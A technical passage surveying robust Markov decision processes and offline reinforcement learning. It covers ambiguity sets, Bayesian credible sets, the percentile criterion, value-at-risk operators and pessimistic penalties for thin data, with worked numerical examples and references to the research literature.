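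Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative in this case. With ten trials, the L1 set misses a true success rate of 0.7 only if at most one trial succeeds. That happens about once in 7,000 records, while the rule allows a miss once in 80 for each distribution.

Leaving out the union bound is a serious omission in a larger problem. Blesch and Eisenhauer study when to replace bus engines, with mileage divided into 78 bins and a separate ambiguity set for each. If the errors in the bins were independent and each set had exactly 95% coverage, all 78 sets would contain the true transition probabilities less than 2% of the time. The coverage argument then no longer proves that a forecast is safe. The forecast can still be safe even if some sets miss them, since errors in different states may offset each other or affect states that the policy rarely visits.

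### An action with no data

With no visits, both formulas give an infinite radius. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so any L1 ball with a radius of 2 or more contains every distribution. The planner then assumes that the action is certain to lead to the worst state on its list. In the two-action example, an untried risky action has a worst-case value of 0.

When an action has never been tried in a state, the uncertainty set must include every transition distribution to guarantee coverage, since there are no data to rule any out. The set can then include absurd models, such as one in an inventory problem where an untried order size empties the warehouse overnight. A planner who knows which next states are physically possible can exclude the others without losing coverage.

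In larger problems, a fair amount of data can have no effect on the worst-case value. With 100 states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the L1 radius stays above 2 until the 39th visit to a state and action, so the first 38 visits don't change that pair's worst-case value.

### Many states

The $2^S$ term contributes $S\log 2$ to the logarithm, so the radius grows roughly as $\sqrt{S}$, and the number of visits needed for a given radius grows roughly as $S$. Reaching a radius of 0.2 takes 289 visits per state and action with two states, 3,881 with 100 and about 35,000 with 1,000. Because there are also more states to visit, the whole dataset has to grow about quadratically with the number of states, as Petrik and Russell point out. With 100 states and two actions, a radius of 0.2 requires about 776,000 transitions.

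Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, note that the L1 error itself scales with $\sqrt{S}$, so the size of the radius is not simply due to a loose inequality. If all 100 next states are equally likely, the average L1 error after 3,881 visits is about 0.13, so a radius of 0.2 is not far too large. The chi-squared radius also grows with the number of outcomes, because any set that covers a whole distribution has to allow for errors in all of its entries. Its 95% point is 3.84 for two outcomes and 123 for 100, which makes the penalty for the same variance more than five times as large.

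Known structure in the transitions reduces the data needed far more than a sharper inequality would. In Ramani's model, every transition depends on random disturbances, such as daily demand, drawn from a single unknown distribution, and the planner knows how each disturbance changes the state. Every observation therefore improves the same estimate, and the planner needs no union bound over states and actions. If demand can take ten values, the L1 formula gives a radius of 0.2 after 497 observations in total, regardless of the number of stock levels.

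When disturbances are continuous, the planner can use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Ramani's radius for disturbances with $m$ components shrinks like $N^{-1/m}$ for large $N$ when $m$ is at least 3. A planner tracking demand for five products would need 32 times as much data to halve the radius.

### Next states that never appear in the data

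A next state with a true probability of 1% is missing from 37% of records with 100 visits. Every model in a KL ball around the raw frequencies gives unseen next states zero probability, however large the radius, so Blesch and Eisenhauer's sets exclude the true model in all those cases.

Reversing the divergence removes this problem. The quantity $N \sum_{s'} \hat p(s') \log\bigl(\hat p(s')/p(s')\bigr)$ is the maximum log-likelihood of the data minus the log-likelihood under $p$. It stays finite even when $p$ gives positive probability to a state that was never observed. After ten successes in ten trials, the 95% set built from the reversed divergence contains every success rate from about 0.83 to 1, including the true rate of 0.95 from the earlier example.

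L1 sets allow for unseen states but give them too much probability. If the risky action had a third outcome, a loss of 100 that has not occurred in 1,000 trials, the L1 radius with $S=3$ would be about 0.117. The worst case would then give the loss a probability of 5.9% and lower the action's value by 6.4, so the planner would reject the action. Yet if the loss had a probability above 0.5%, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 trials would be smaller than the failure rate that the rule gives each distribution. A probability of 0.5% would lower the value by only about 0.5.

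Petrik and Russell avoid this excess in their experiments by treating next states missing from the data as impossible. This makes the L1 sets much less conservative when only a few next states are likely, but the proof of coverage no longer applies.

### A record that keeps growing

The figure of 289 trials applies when the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the planner recomputes the radius after every trial, the set has many chances to exclude the true model, and the probability that it does so at least once is higher than $\delta$.

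*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) handles this with another union bound, over updates. The $k$-th update gets a failure rate proportional to $\delta/(2k^2)$. Because the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is less than 2, the total failure rate stays below $\delta$ however long the process runs. In the two-action example with an update after every trial, this delays the switch from 289 to 1,016 trials. The extra allowance grows only logarithmically with the number of updates, so the radius still shrinks towards zero.

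### The case for coverage and what it costs

Coverage has the advantage of needing no prior. The set also concerns only the transitions, so a firm can reuse it after changing its prices or discount factor. If the set contains the true model, no policy's forecast under the new rewards will be too optimistic. A manager can therefore compare the robust policy with the current one, or with a simpler one that staff would find easier to follow, without further statistical correction.

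The cost shows up in the guaranteed return. Russel and colleagues tested several sets on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which a swimmer can drift downstream for a small reward or struggle upstream for a large one. With 100 samples for each state and action, the L1 set guaranteed a return of 490 at 95% confidence. An L1 set of the same shape with a Bayesian radius guaranteed 2,278. Accepting a confidence of only 50% raised the first figure to just 498, so a planner who finds the L1 set too cautious gains little by relaxing $\delta$. (How to choose the confidence level by performance is a separate question.)

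Much of this caution protects against errors that do not affect the decision. In the earlier problem with 100 states and 3,881 visits, if the next states are worth between 0 and 10, the L1 penalty can be as large as 1. But for values fixed in advance, the estimated average value has a standard deviation of at most 0.08, because errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel in the average. A penalty of 1 is therefore more than 12 standard deviations.

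Petrik and Russell show that a forecast can be safe even when the set excludes the true model. It is enough that, in every state, the worst-case average of the next state's robust value under the chosen policy does not exceed the true average. Sets built to meet only this condition can be much smaller than sets built to contain the true model.

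## Protecting the value instead of the whole model

Petrik and Russell's condition for a safe forecast concerns only the value function that the planner computes. The planner generally needs a prior to build sets that meet only this condition.

### Why one value function is enough

Fix a policy $\pi$ with robust value $\hat v$ and true value $v$. Let $\hat T$ be the policy's worst-case update and $T$ its update under the true probabilities. Each value is the fixed point of its update, so $\hat v = \hat T \hat v$ and $v = Tv$.

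Now suppose that $\hat T \hat v \le T \hat v$ in every state, meaning that the worst-case update gives no more than the true update when both start from $\hat v$. Then

$$\hat v - v = \hat T \hat v - T v \;\le\; T \hat v - T v = \gamma P^\pi(\hat v - v).$$

The overestimate in any state is therefore at most $\gamma$ times an average of the overestimates in the next states. If the largest overestimate is $d$, then $d \le \gamma d$. This is impossible for a positive $d$ because $\gamma < 1$, so the forecast is safe in every state.

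The supposition concerns only $\hat v$. With $w(s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \hat v(s')$, it requires

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,w(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,w(s')$$

for the action that the policy takes in each state. A set that contains the true distribution satisfies this inequality for every possible $w$ and every policy at once. The planner pays for all of those guarantees and uses one.

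The last step works in a Bayesian analysis, where the data are fixed and the true probabilities are uncertain. The planner computes $\hat v$ from the data, so $\hat v$ is a known constant, and the inequality only has to hold at that constant with probability $1-\delta$. This argument does not carry over to a frequentist analysis, where the true probabilities are fixed and the data are random, because $\hat v$ then varies with the same sampling errors that the set should guard against. Petrik and Russell say that their method does not work for frequentist guarantees.

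A single decision with known payoffs is an exception, because the planner knows $w$ before seeing any data. In the two-action example, the outcomes are always worth 10 and 0, so the only dangerous error is overestimating the success rate. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of overestimating it by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$. If this limit is set to $\delta/(SA) = 0.05/4$, the failure rate for each state and action in the L1 rule, the margin $t$ falls below 0.1 at 220 trials, compared with 289 for the L1 set.

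The difference is much larger with more states. Suppose the planner has 100 states and two actions and wants a penalty of at most a tenth of the spread in $w$. The L1 set needs 3,881 visits to each state-action pair, while the one-sided bound for a fixed $w$ needs 415. With 1,000 states, the figures are about 35,000 and 530. The second figure depends on the number of states only through $\log(SA/\delta)$, because the planner no longer has to allow for an error in every subset of next states.

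A frequentist planner can get part of this saving if it knows how the states rank by value. In some inventory problems more stock is never worse, and in some medical problems a sicker patient is never better off. For value functions that respect such an order, Petrik and Russell replace the $2^S$ in the L1 formula with $S$, which reduces the number of visits from 3,881 to 645. The planning algorithm must then keep its value functions in that order.

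### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and updates it with the data to get a posterior. For a discrete set of next states, the usual choice of prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters work like counts. Suppose an action has three possible next states, each with a prior count of 1, and the data contain 3, 2 and 5 transitions to them. The posterior counts are then 4, 3 and 6, and the posterior mean is about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46).

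A credible set is a region that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russell draw many distributions from the posterior and measure the L1 distance of each from the posterior mean. The set's radius is the distance that only a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws exceed. With 100 states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, that fraction is one in 4,000, so the planner needs many thousands of draws to estimate the radius.

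The resulting forecasts are safe for every policy with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. Unlike the L1 formula, the radius adapts to the data and to any information in the prior. But a credible set must still cover most of the posterior in every direction, including those that don't affect the value.

An example in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows how protecting the whole model adds pessimism. An action leads to three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior counts are 10, 10 and 1. The posterior mean of the expected reward is 0.19. The 80% credible set for the transition probabilities has a radius of 0.277, and the worst expected reward within it is 0.025. But the expected reward exceeds 0.15 (the paper gives 0.17) with posterior probability 80%. Most of the set's extra pessimism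 comes from covering uncertainty about how probability is split between the two 0.25 states, which doesn't affect the expected reward.

### Fitting the set to the value function

The best set would be easy to find if the planner knew $\hat v$, but $\hat v$ is the solution of the robust problem, which depends on the set. If $\hat v$ were known, the planner could draw distributions from the posterior, compute the average of $\hat v$ over next states under each, and take the value $g$ that only a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of these averages fall below. Any set that includes at least one distribution with an average of $g$ or less would then be safe.

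Robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), from Russel and Petrik's *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), deals with this circle by trial and error. In the 2019 version the algorithm keeps a list of candidate value functions and works as follows:

1. Put an initial guess on the list.
2. For each state and action, and for each value function on the list, compute the threshold $g$ from posterior draws.
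3. Find the smallest L1 ball that includes, for each listed value function, at least one distribution whose average is no higher than its threshold. A linear program chooses the centre and the radius together.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new policy and a new $\hat v$.
5. Check whether the balls are also safe for the new $\hat v$. If so, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

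When the algorithm stops, the worst case in each ball is at most $g$. For any one state and action, $g$ exceeds the true average with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the worst case is at most the true average for every state and action. The ball need not be centred on the posterior mean, and it may exclude most of the posterior probability.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop, because each new set of balls may produce a value function for which those balls are not safe. Petrik and Russell switch to credible sets if it is still running after 100 rounds, so in hard cases the planner still ends up with the larger sets.

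Intersecting the best sets for all value functions does not protect against every value function either. For a known value function $w$, the best set contains all distributions under which the average of $w$ is at least the threshold. For some $w$, the intersection of these sets can exclude every distribution whose average is as low as the threshold. The worst case over the intersection is then too high for that $w$, and the forecast is unsafe.

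As with coverage, the guarantee is only that the forecast is safe, and a safe forecast can still be useless.

### How often the forecasts failed

Petrik and Russell first tested the sets on one Bellman update with five next states worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and recorded how often the 95% forecast exceeded the true value. A correctly sized set should fail this way about 5% of the time. The L1 sets from Hoeffding's inequality and the credible sets never failed, while RSVF failed about 5% of the time and gave the tightest forecasts of the three. The posterior mean alone came closer to the true value on average but offered no useful protection against overestimating it.

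This result confirms that the construction works under ideal conditions. The value function was given, so RSVF needed only one round and the circular dependence never arose. The true probabilities were also drawn from the planner's own prior, so the prior was guaranteed to be correct.

A second version of the test was inspired by inventory management. Demand followed a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and the planner had an informative prior for the mean. Credible sets gave much tighter forecasts than the L1 sets, and RSVF again improved on the credible sets.

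Even RSVF was too cautious on complete MDPs. In RiverSwim, the swimmer problem, with a uniform prior and 100 repetitions, credible sets barely improved on the L1 sets. RSVF improved a good deal on both, but none of its forecasts failed. The other test was a population model with 20 population levels, in which a manager decides whether to treat an outbreak. With an informative prior, again no robust forecast failed, although the target was only 90% confidence.

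A likely reason is that every state gets its own worst case. Suppose a policy passes once through each of 100 states, and the errors in the states' values are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of 10, so a margin of 16.4 is enough for 95% confidence. Protecting each state separately at a failure rate of 0.05/100 requires a margin of 3.29 per state, or 329 in total. Petrik and Russell expect that moving beyond rectangular sets would remove some of this excess.

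Their experiments measure how far the forecast falls below the true optimal value. A tighter forecast helps a manager decide whether to deploy a policy, but the same policy can come with a tighter or looser forecast.

### The percentile criterion

The sum over 100 states suggests a more direct approach, which is to protect the policy's total return and ignore the individual states. Delage and Mannor proposed this objective, the percentile criterion, in 2010. The planner looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

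$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\bigl[\rho(\pi, P) \ge y \mid \text{data}\bigr] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\rho(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, and the probability is over models drawn from the posterior. The best $y$ for a given policy is the $\delta$-quantile of its expected return, known in finance as the value at risk. The quantile is over possible models, so it excludes the randomness within a single run.

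The criterion defines exactly the guarantee a safe return estimate should give, but optimizing it is NP-hard. For example, if the posterior is replaced with 100 equally likely models and $\delta = 0.05$, the planner may ignore five models and must do well in the other 95. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five, and the best choice depends on the policy. Because one model governs the whole MDP, the planner must also ignore the same five in every state, so it cannot solve the problem state by state.

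*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) surveys exact methods, which use mixed-integer programs with a binary variable for each choice in the policy and a separate value function for each model. These methods had been limited to small MDPs. Delage and Mannor efficiently solved an easy case, in which the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are normally distributed.

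Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the criterion does not in general satisfy any Bellman equation over the ordinary states. They consider every policy score that depends only on the distribution of the policy's return over models and never falls when the return rises in every model. If the true model stays the same throughout, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in general. If a new model is drawn in every period, the average does too.

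The proof shows that a Bellman equation can hold only if the score of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their scores. Quantiles do not meet this condition. For example, two independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 each have a 5% quantile of −1.645. These quantiles add up to −3.29, but the 5% quantile of the summed errors is −2.33.

Averages fail for a different reason, which Benyamine and colleagues illustrate with a machine that gives a reward of 1 in each period while it runs. The machine keeps running from one period to the next with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$. If $X$ never changes, the expected value is the average of $1/(1-X/2)$, which is $2\log 2 \approx 1.386$. One Bellman update with the average $X$ changes this value to 1.347, so it is not a fixed point. A machine that has survived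 one period probably has a high $X$ and therefore a higher expected value than a new one, but the update assigns both the same value. A policy needs memory to use that evidence, and the best policy for the percentile criterion may need memory too.

### The value-at-risk operator

Since the exact criterion is out of reach, Lobo and colleagues compute a lower bound on it. They put the quantile inside the Bellman operator:

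$$T_{\text{VaR}}\,v(s) = \max_a\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Bigl[\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s,a,s')\bigl(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The tilde marks transition probabilities drawn from the posterior, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile over those draws. For each action, the planner samples models, computes the action's value under each, and finds the quantile. It then takes the action with the highest quantile and repeats the update until the values converge.

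This procedure always converges. The quantile never falls when all the values rise, and adding a constant $c$ to every $v(s')$ adds exactly $\gamma c$ to the quantile. Any operator with these two properties is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The operator is equivalent to a robust one whose ambiguity set changes with $v$, so at the fixed point the set fits the final value function. RSVF searches for such a match by trial and error and may never find one.

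Lobo and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = \delta/S$, each policy's computed value is at most its true value in every state, with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The planner divides $\delta$ only by the number of states because a fixed policy takes one action in each. Since the data determine the chosen policy, the guarantee covers that policy too. For a large number $N$ of observations, the computed value falls short of the best possible percentile return by at most

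$$\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives normal quantiles and $\sigma/\sqrt N$ is the largest posterior standard deviation of any one-step value. The gap closes as data accumulate, though at $\gamma = 0.98$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes it 50 times larger.

They also compare the sizes of the sets when the posterior is close to normal. Any credible set then extends further than the value-at-risk set by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,1-\alpha}}\,/\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ in at least one direction, where $\chi^2_{S-1,1-\alpha}$ is a chi-squared quantile. At 95% confidence, this factor is about 1.2 for two next states, 1.9 for five and 6.7 for 100.

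In the two-action example the saving is modest, because with two outcomes the estimate can be wrong in only one direction. If the observed frequency stays at 0.7, the posterior for the success probability is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/n}$. At the failure rate used for the other sets, $0.05/4$, the quantile is 2.24 standard deviations below the mean and rises above 0.6 at 106 trials. An exact calculation with a uniform prior gives about 120 trials. With Lobo and colleagues' rate of $\delta/S$, the normal approximation gives 81 trials.

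Most of the drop from 220 trials to 106 comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the normal tail, which saves 94. Using the variance in the data, 0.21, instead of the largest possible variance, 0.25, saves the other 20.

Lobo and colleagues tested the operator on RiverSwim, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest population model with 50 states and five actions. They computed policies from one sample of posterior models and evaluated them on another. The table gives the return that each method's policy reached or exceeded in 95% of the test models.

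| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk operator | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible L1 sets | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible L1 sets with optimized weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust method | 61.8 | 461 | −6,933 |
| L1 sets from Hoeffding's inequality | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The weighted sets follow *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), which reshapes the ball to allow less error where error would reduce the value most. In the inventory problem, this reshaping closes nearly all of the gap between credible sets and the value-at-risk operator. The operator's clearest advantage is in the pest model. In RiverSwim, the Bayesian sets do about as well as the operator, within experimental uncertainty.

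The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so these results assume the prior is correct, as Petrik and Russell's did. The operator also treats each state and action separately and ignores links between their errors, which Lobo and colleagues call its main limitation.

### Averaging over the posterior

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the percentile criterion ignores both average performance and how bad things get below the quantile. Two policies with the same 5% quantile count as equal even if one does far worse than the other in the worst 4% of models under the posterior. The soft-robust method in the table gives weight to both the average return and the bad cases. It came first in the inventory problem. When Lobo and colleagues relaxed the confidence level from 95% to 70%, it also beat the value-at-risk operator in RiverSwim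 and the pest model, although it offers no probabilistic guarantee.

The usual measure of the bad cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average value over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models. It is more cautious than the $\alpha$-quantile because it averages the values below that quantile. For the risky action alone, without dividing $\delta$ among states and actions, the planner switches at 57 trials with the 5% quantile and at 90 with the 5% CVaR. It switches at 14 when averaging over the worst half of the posterior. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 towards 0 moves the planner smoothly from the plain average towards the worst case.

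Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply a risk measure such as CVaR at every step of the dynamic program. Their finite-horizon model also takes into account that more data will arrive in later periods, which an ordinary robust MDP ignores. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the infinite-horizon version, where the value solves a Bellman equation for a given posterior:

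$$v(s) = \max_a \Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho\Bigl(\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the risk measure, and for simplicity the reward depends only on the state and action. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile for $\rho$, which gives the value-at-risk operator again. They show that a low quantile shifts the computed value below the true value, a high one shifts it above, and the shift shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

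Applying the risk measure at every step restores dynamic programming but makes the result harder to interpret. The computed number is a quantile of an average that already contains quantiles from later steps, so, as Benyamine and colleagues note, it is no longer the CVaR or quantile of anything simple. Caution also builds up from step to step, as it did in the sum over 100 states.

### How much depends on the prior

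All these methods have the weakness that their guarantees depend on the prior. A posterior probability of 95% means that if the true model were drawn from the prior, the forecast would be safe in 95% of cases, but for a particular true model it could fail every time.

Suppose the risky action actually succeeds half the time and is worth 5. The planner's prior, perhaps based on a similar product, is equivalent to 200 earlier trials with 160 successes. After ten new trials, the planner's safe value for the risky action is about 7 even if all ten failed, so it exceeds the true value whatever the results of the trials. If half of all further trials succeed, the planner switches to the safe action only after about 190 of them. An L1 set around the observed frequencies would have led it to the safe action from the start.

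The prior counts most when data are scarce, which is also when a planner most needs protection. Data eventually outweigh the prior, and this is the usual reply to concerns about it. Under mild conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate from the data alone, and Lobo and colleagues assume this in their large-sample results.

The planner doesn't need a strong prior. RSVF improved on the L1 sets in RiverSwim with a uniform prior, so much of the gain comes from protecting only the value that matters. With two outcomes, a uniform prior is equivalent to two extra trials, which soon make little difference as data accumulate.

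With many next states, however, a uniform prior can outweigh the data. Suppose an action has 100 possible next states, and all ten recorded transitions led to one state worth 0, while the others are each worth 10. The uniform prior adds a count of 1 to each state, so the observed state's posterior mean probability is only 11/110, or 10%. Even the 5% quantile of the action's value is about 8.5, although every recorded transition led to a state worth 0. If the planner instead gives each state a prior count of 0.01, the whole prior weighs as much as one observation, and the posterior mean value falls to 0.9.

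## Penalties for thin data in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy using a fixed dataset, without trying out actions first. Researchers study it for fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The data usually come from another policy, so one action may appear thousands of times in a state and another only once. Most methods subtract a penalty from each estimated value and make it larger where there are fewer data. Taking the worst case over a ball of transition probabilities also subtracts a penalty, but these methods use neither an explicit ambiguity set nor a prior.

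### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give the basic algorithm for a problem that lasts $H$ periods, with rewards between 0 and 1. It starts at the last period and works backwards. In period $h$ the planner does the following for each state:

1. Estimate the value of each action as its average reward plus the average of the computed value $\hat v_{h+1}$ over the recorded next states.
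2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Raise negative results to zero, and cut any result above $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining periods can pay.
4. Take the action with the highest result, which becomes $\hat v_h(s)$.

The only requirement on the penalty is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and period.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such penalty. Let $n$ be the visit count, $R$ the spread between the best and worst outcomes, and $L$ the logarithm of one over the failure rate allowed for each state and action. Then

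$$\Gamma = R\sqrt{\frac{L}{2n}}.$$

Bernstein's inequality replaces most of the spread with the variance of the outcome $w$:

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,L}{n}} + \frac{RL}{3n}.$$

The Hoeffding and Bernstein penalties both fall with the square root of the visit count, but the Bernstein penalty, which uses the variance, is much smaller when the outcome rarely varies. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 10 except for a 0.1% chance of nothing, and $L = \log 80$, as in the two-action example. After 1,000 trials, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.47 and the Bernstein penalty is 0.04. A standard version of the Bernstein penalty that estimates the variance from the same data is about 0.15.

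In the two-action example, the variance form barely helps, because a success rate of 0.7 has close to the maximum variance. The planner switches to the risky action at 220 trials under Hoeffding's inequality, at 213 if it knows the variance, and at about 420 if it has to estimate the variance.

Both inequalities require a value function fixed in advance, but $\hat v_{h+1}$ is computed from the data. That dependence kept Petrik and Russell's value-based sets from giving frequentist guarantees. One remedy is to split the data, compute $\hat v_{h+1}$ from one part and use another part for the update in period $h$. This leaves less data for each update.

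### Why errors under the chosen policy drop out

Jin and colleagues explain the penalty's advantage over the plug-in policy with a short calculation. Let $e_h(s,a)$ be the true Bellman update of $\hat v_{h+1}$ minus the computed value of action $a$ in state $s$. A negative $e_h$ means the planner has overvalued the action.

Follow the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ from the starting state. In each period the computed value is off by $e_h$, and the remaining error passes to the next state. The planner's total overestimate of its own policy is therefore

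$$\hat v_1 - v_1^{\hat\pi} = -\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e_h].$$

Now follow the optimal policy $\pi^*$ instead. The planner's action always has a computed value at least as high as that of the optimal action, so

$$v_1^* - \hat v_1 \le \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_h].$$

Adding the two lines gives a bound on the loss:

$$v_1^* - v_1^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_h].$$

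For the plug-in policy, each $e_h$ can lie anywhere between $-\Gamma_h$ and $\Gamma_h$, so the bound includes errors under both the plug-in policy and the optimal policy. The errors under the plug-in policy are the dangerous ones because of the optimizer's curse, which is strongest for actions rarely tried in the data.

Subtracting $\Gamma_h$ from every estimate moves $e_h$ into the range from 0 to $2\Gamma_h$. The sum over the chosen policy can no longer add to the loss, which leaves

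$$v_1^* - v_1^{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h].$$

Only the data along the optimal policy's path matter now, even though the planner does not know which path that is.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.7, and the dataset contains 1,000 trials of it. Twenty other actions give 10 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains one trial of each. At least one of the twenty almost certainly succeeded in its trial, so the plug-in planner estimates that action's value at 10, takes it and receives 5 on average. The pessimistic planner subtracts more than 10 from the estimate for every action with a single trial. It values the well-tried action at about 6.5, takes it and receives 7 on average. Adding a hundred more actions with one trial each would raise the penalties only slightly, because they depend on the number of actions only through a logarithm.

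### How much data the optimal policy needs

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well a record serves the optimal policy with a single number, the concentrability coefficient:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the record that the pair $(s,a)$ makes up, and $d^*(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on it. If an agent following the optimal policy produced the record, $C^*$ is 1. If the optimal policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the record, $C^*$ is at least 50.

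The sample size follows from the loss bound. With $N$ transitions in total, a pair has about $N\mu \ge N d^*/C^*$ visits, so its penalty is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/(N d^*)}$. Averaging over the optimal policy's time gives

$$\sum_{s,a} d^*\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N d^*}} = \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{d^*} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S C^*}{N}},$$

because the optimal policy uses at most one action in each of the $S$ states and its shares of time add up to 1. With discounting, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ periods. The penalties accumulate over that many periods, and the Hoeffding form has a spread of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in each. The loss is therefore of order $\sqrt{SC^*/N}\,/\,(1-\gamma)^2$, and a loss of at most $\epsilon$ takes about $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ transitions.

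The variance form saves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 at $\gamma = 0.98$. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance in every period, but no policy can face that. The discounted variances along a path add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The remaining amount is the minimax sample size, the order of data that any method needs on the hardest problem with a given $C^*$:

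$$N \approx \frac{S C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}.$$

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the lower bound on sample complexity. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that value iteration with a Bernstein penalty matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, at every level of accuracy.

The formula can require less data than an accurate transition model would. With 10,000 states and two actions, the model has 200 million probabilities. For $C^* = 2$, $\gamma = 0.98$ and a loss of 10 on a scale of 50, the formula gives 25 million transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. With that much data, most of the estimated probabilities would be far off, but the planner uses them only to average the value function over next states.

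When an expert made the record, copying the expert's choices can work better than pessimism. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded choices in the two-action example were the risky action. A planner that copies the most frequent choice takes the risky action and earns 7. A planner with a Hoeffding penalty takes the safe action, because 70 trials of the risky action are well short of the 220 it needs. If the expert picks the best action 70% of the time, copying the majority of 100 choices picks the wrong action in fewer than one in 10,000 records.

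Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in a single repeated decision with $C^*$ below 2, the error of this copying rule falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. No pessimistic penalty is optimal both for $C^*$ below 2 and for larger $C^*$ unless the planner knows which range applies. When the decision depends on at least two observed situations, the error cannot fall exponentially, and the pessimistic rule is optimal for every $C^*$.

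### Reaching the minimum with an ambiguity set

*Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2024) examines whether robust dynamic programming can do as well as these penalties. It first uses a coverage-based L1 set whose radius grows with $\sqrt S$, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the loss bound and a factor of $S$ to the sample size.

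Their alternative is a value-based set, a ball in chi-squared divergence:

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{(p(s')-\hat P(s,a,s'))^2}{\hat P(s,a,s')} \;\le\; \rho = \frac{48}{n}\log\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}.$$

When the worst distribution has no negative entries, the inner minimum lowers the expected value by exactly $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(w)}$. Because $\rho$ shrinks like $1/n$, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)/n}$, which is the main part of Bernstein's penalty. Ordinary robust value iteration already includes this penalty, so it doesn't have to be calculated separately.

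The true model may lie outside this ball and, as with a KL ball, certainly does if some possible next state is missing from the data. The proof does not require the ball to contain the true model. It shows that the reduction in value from planning for the worst case offsets enough of the estimation error to keep the policy's loss small. But the computed value is not guaranteed to be a safe estimate of the policy's return.

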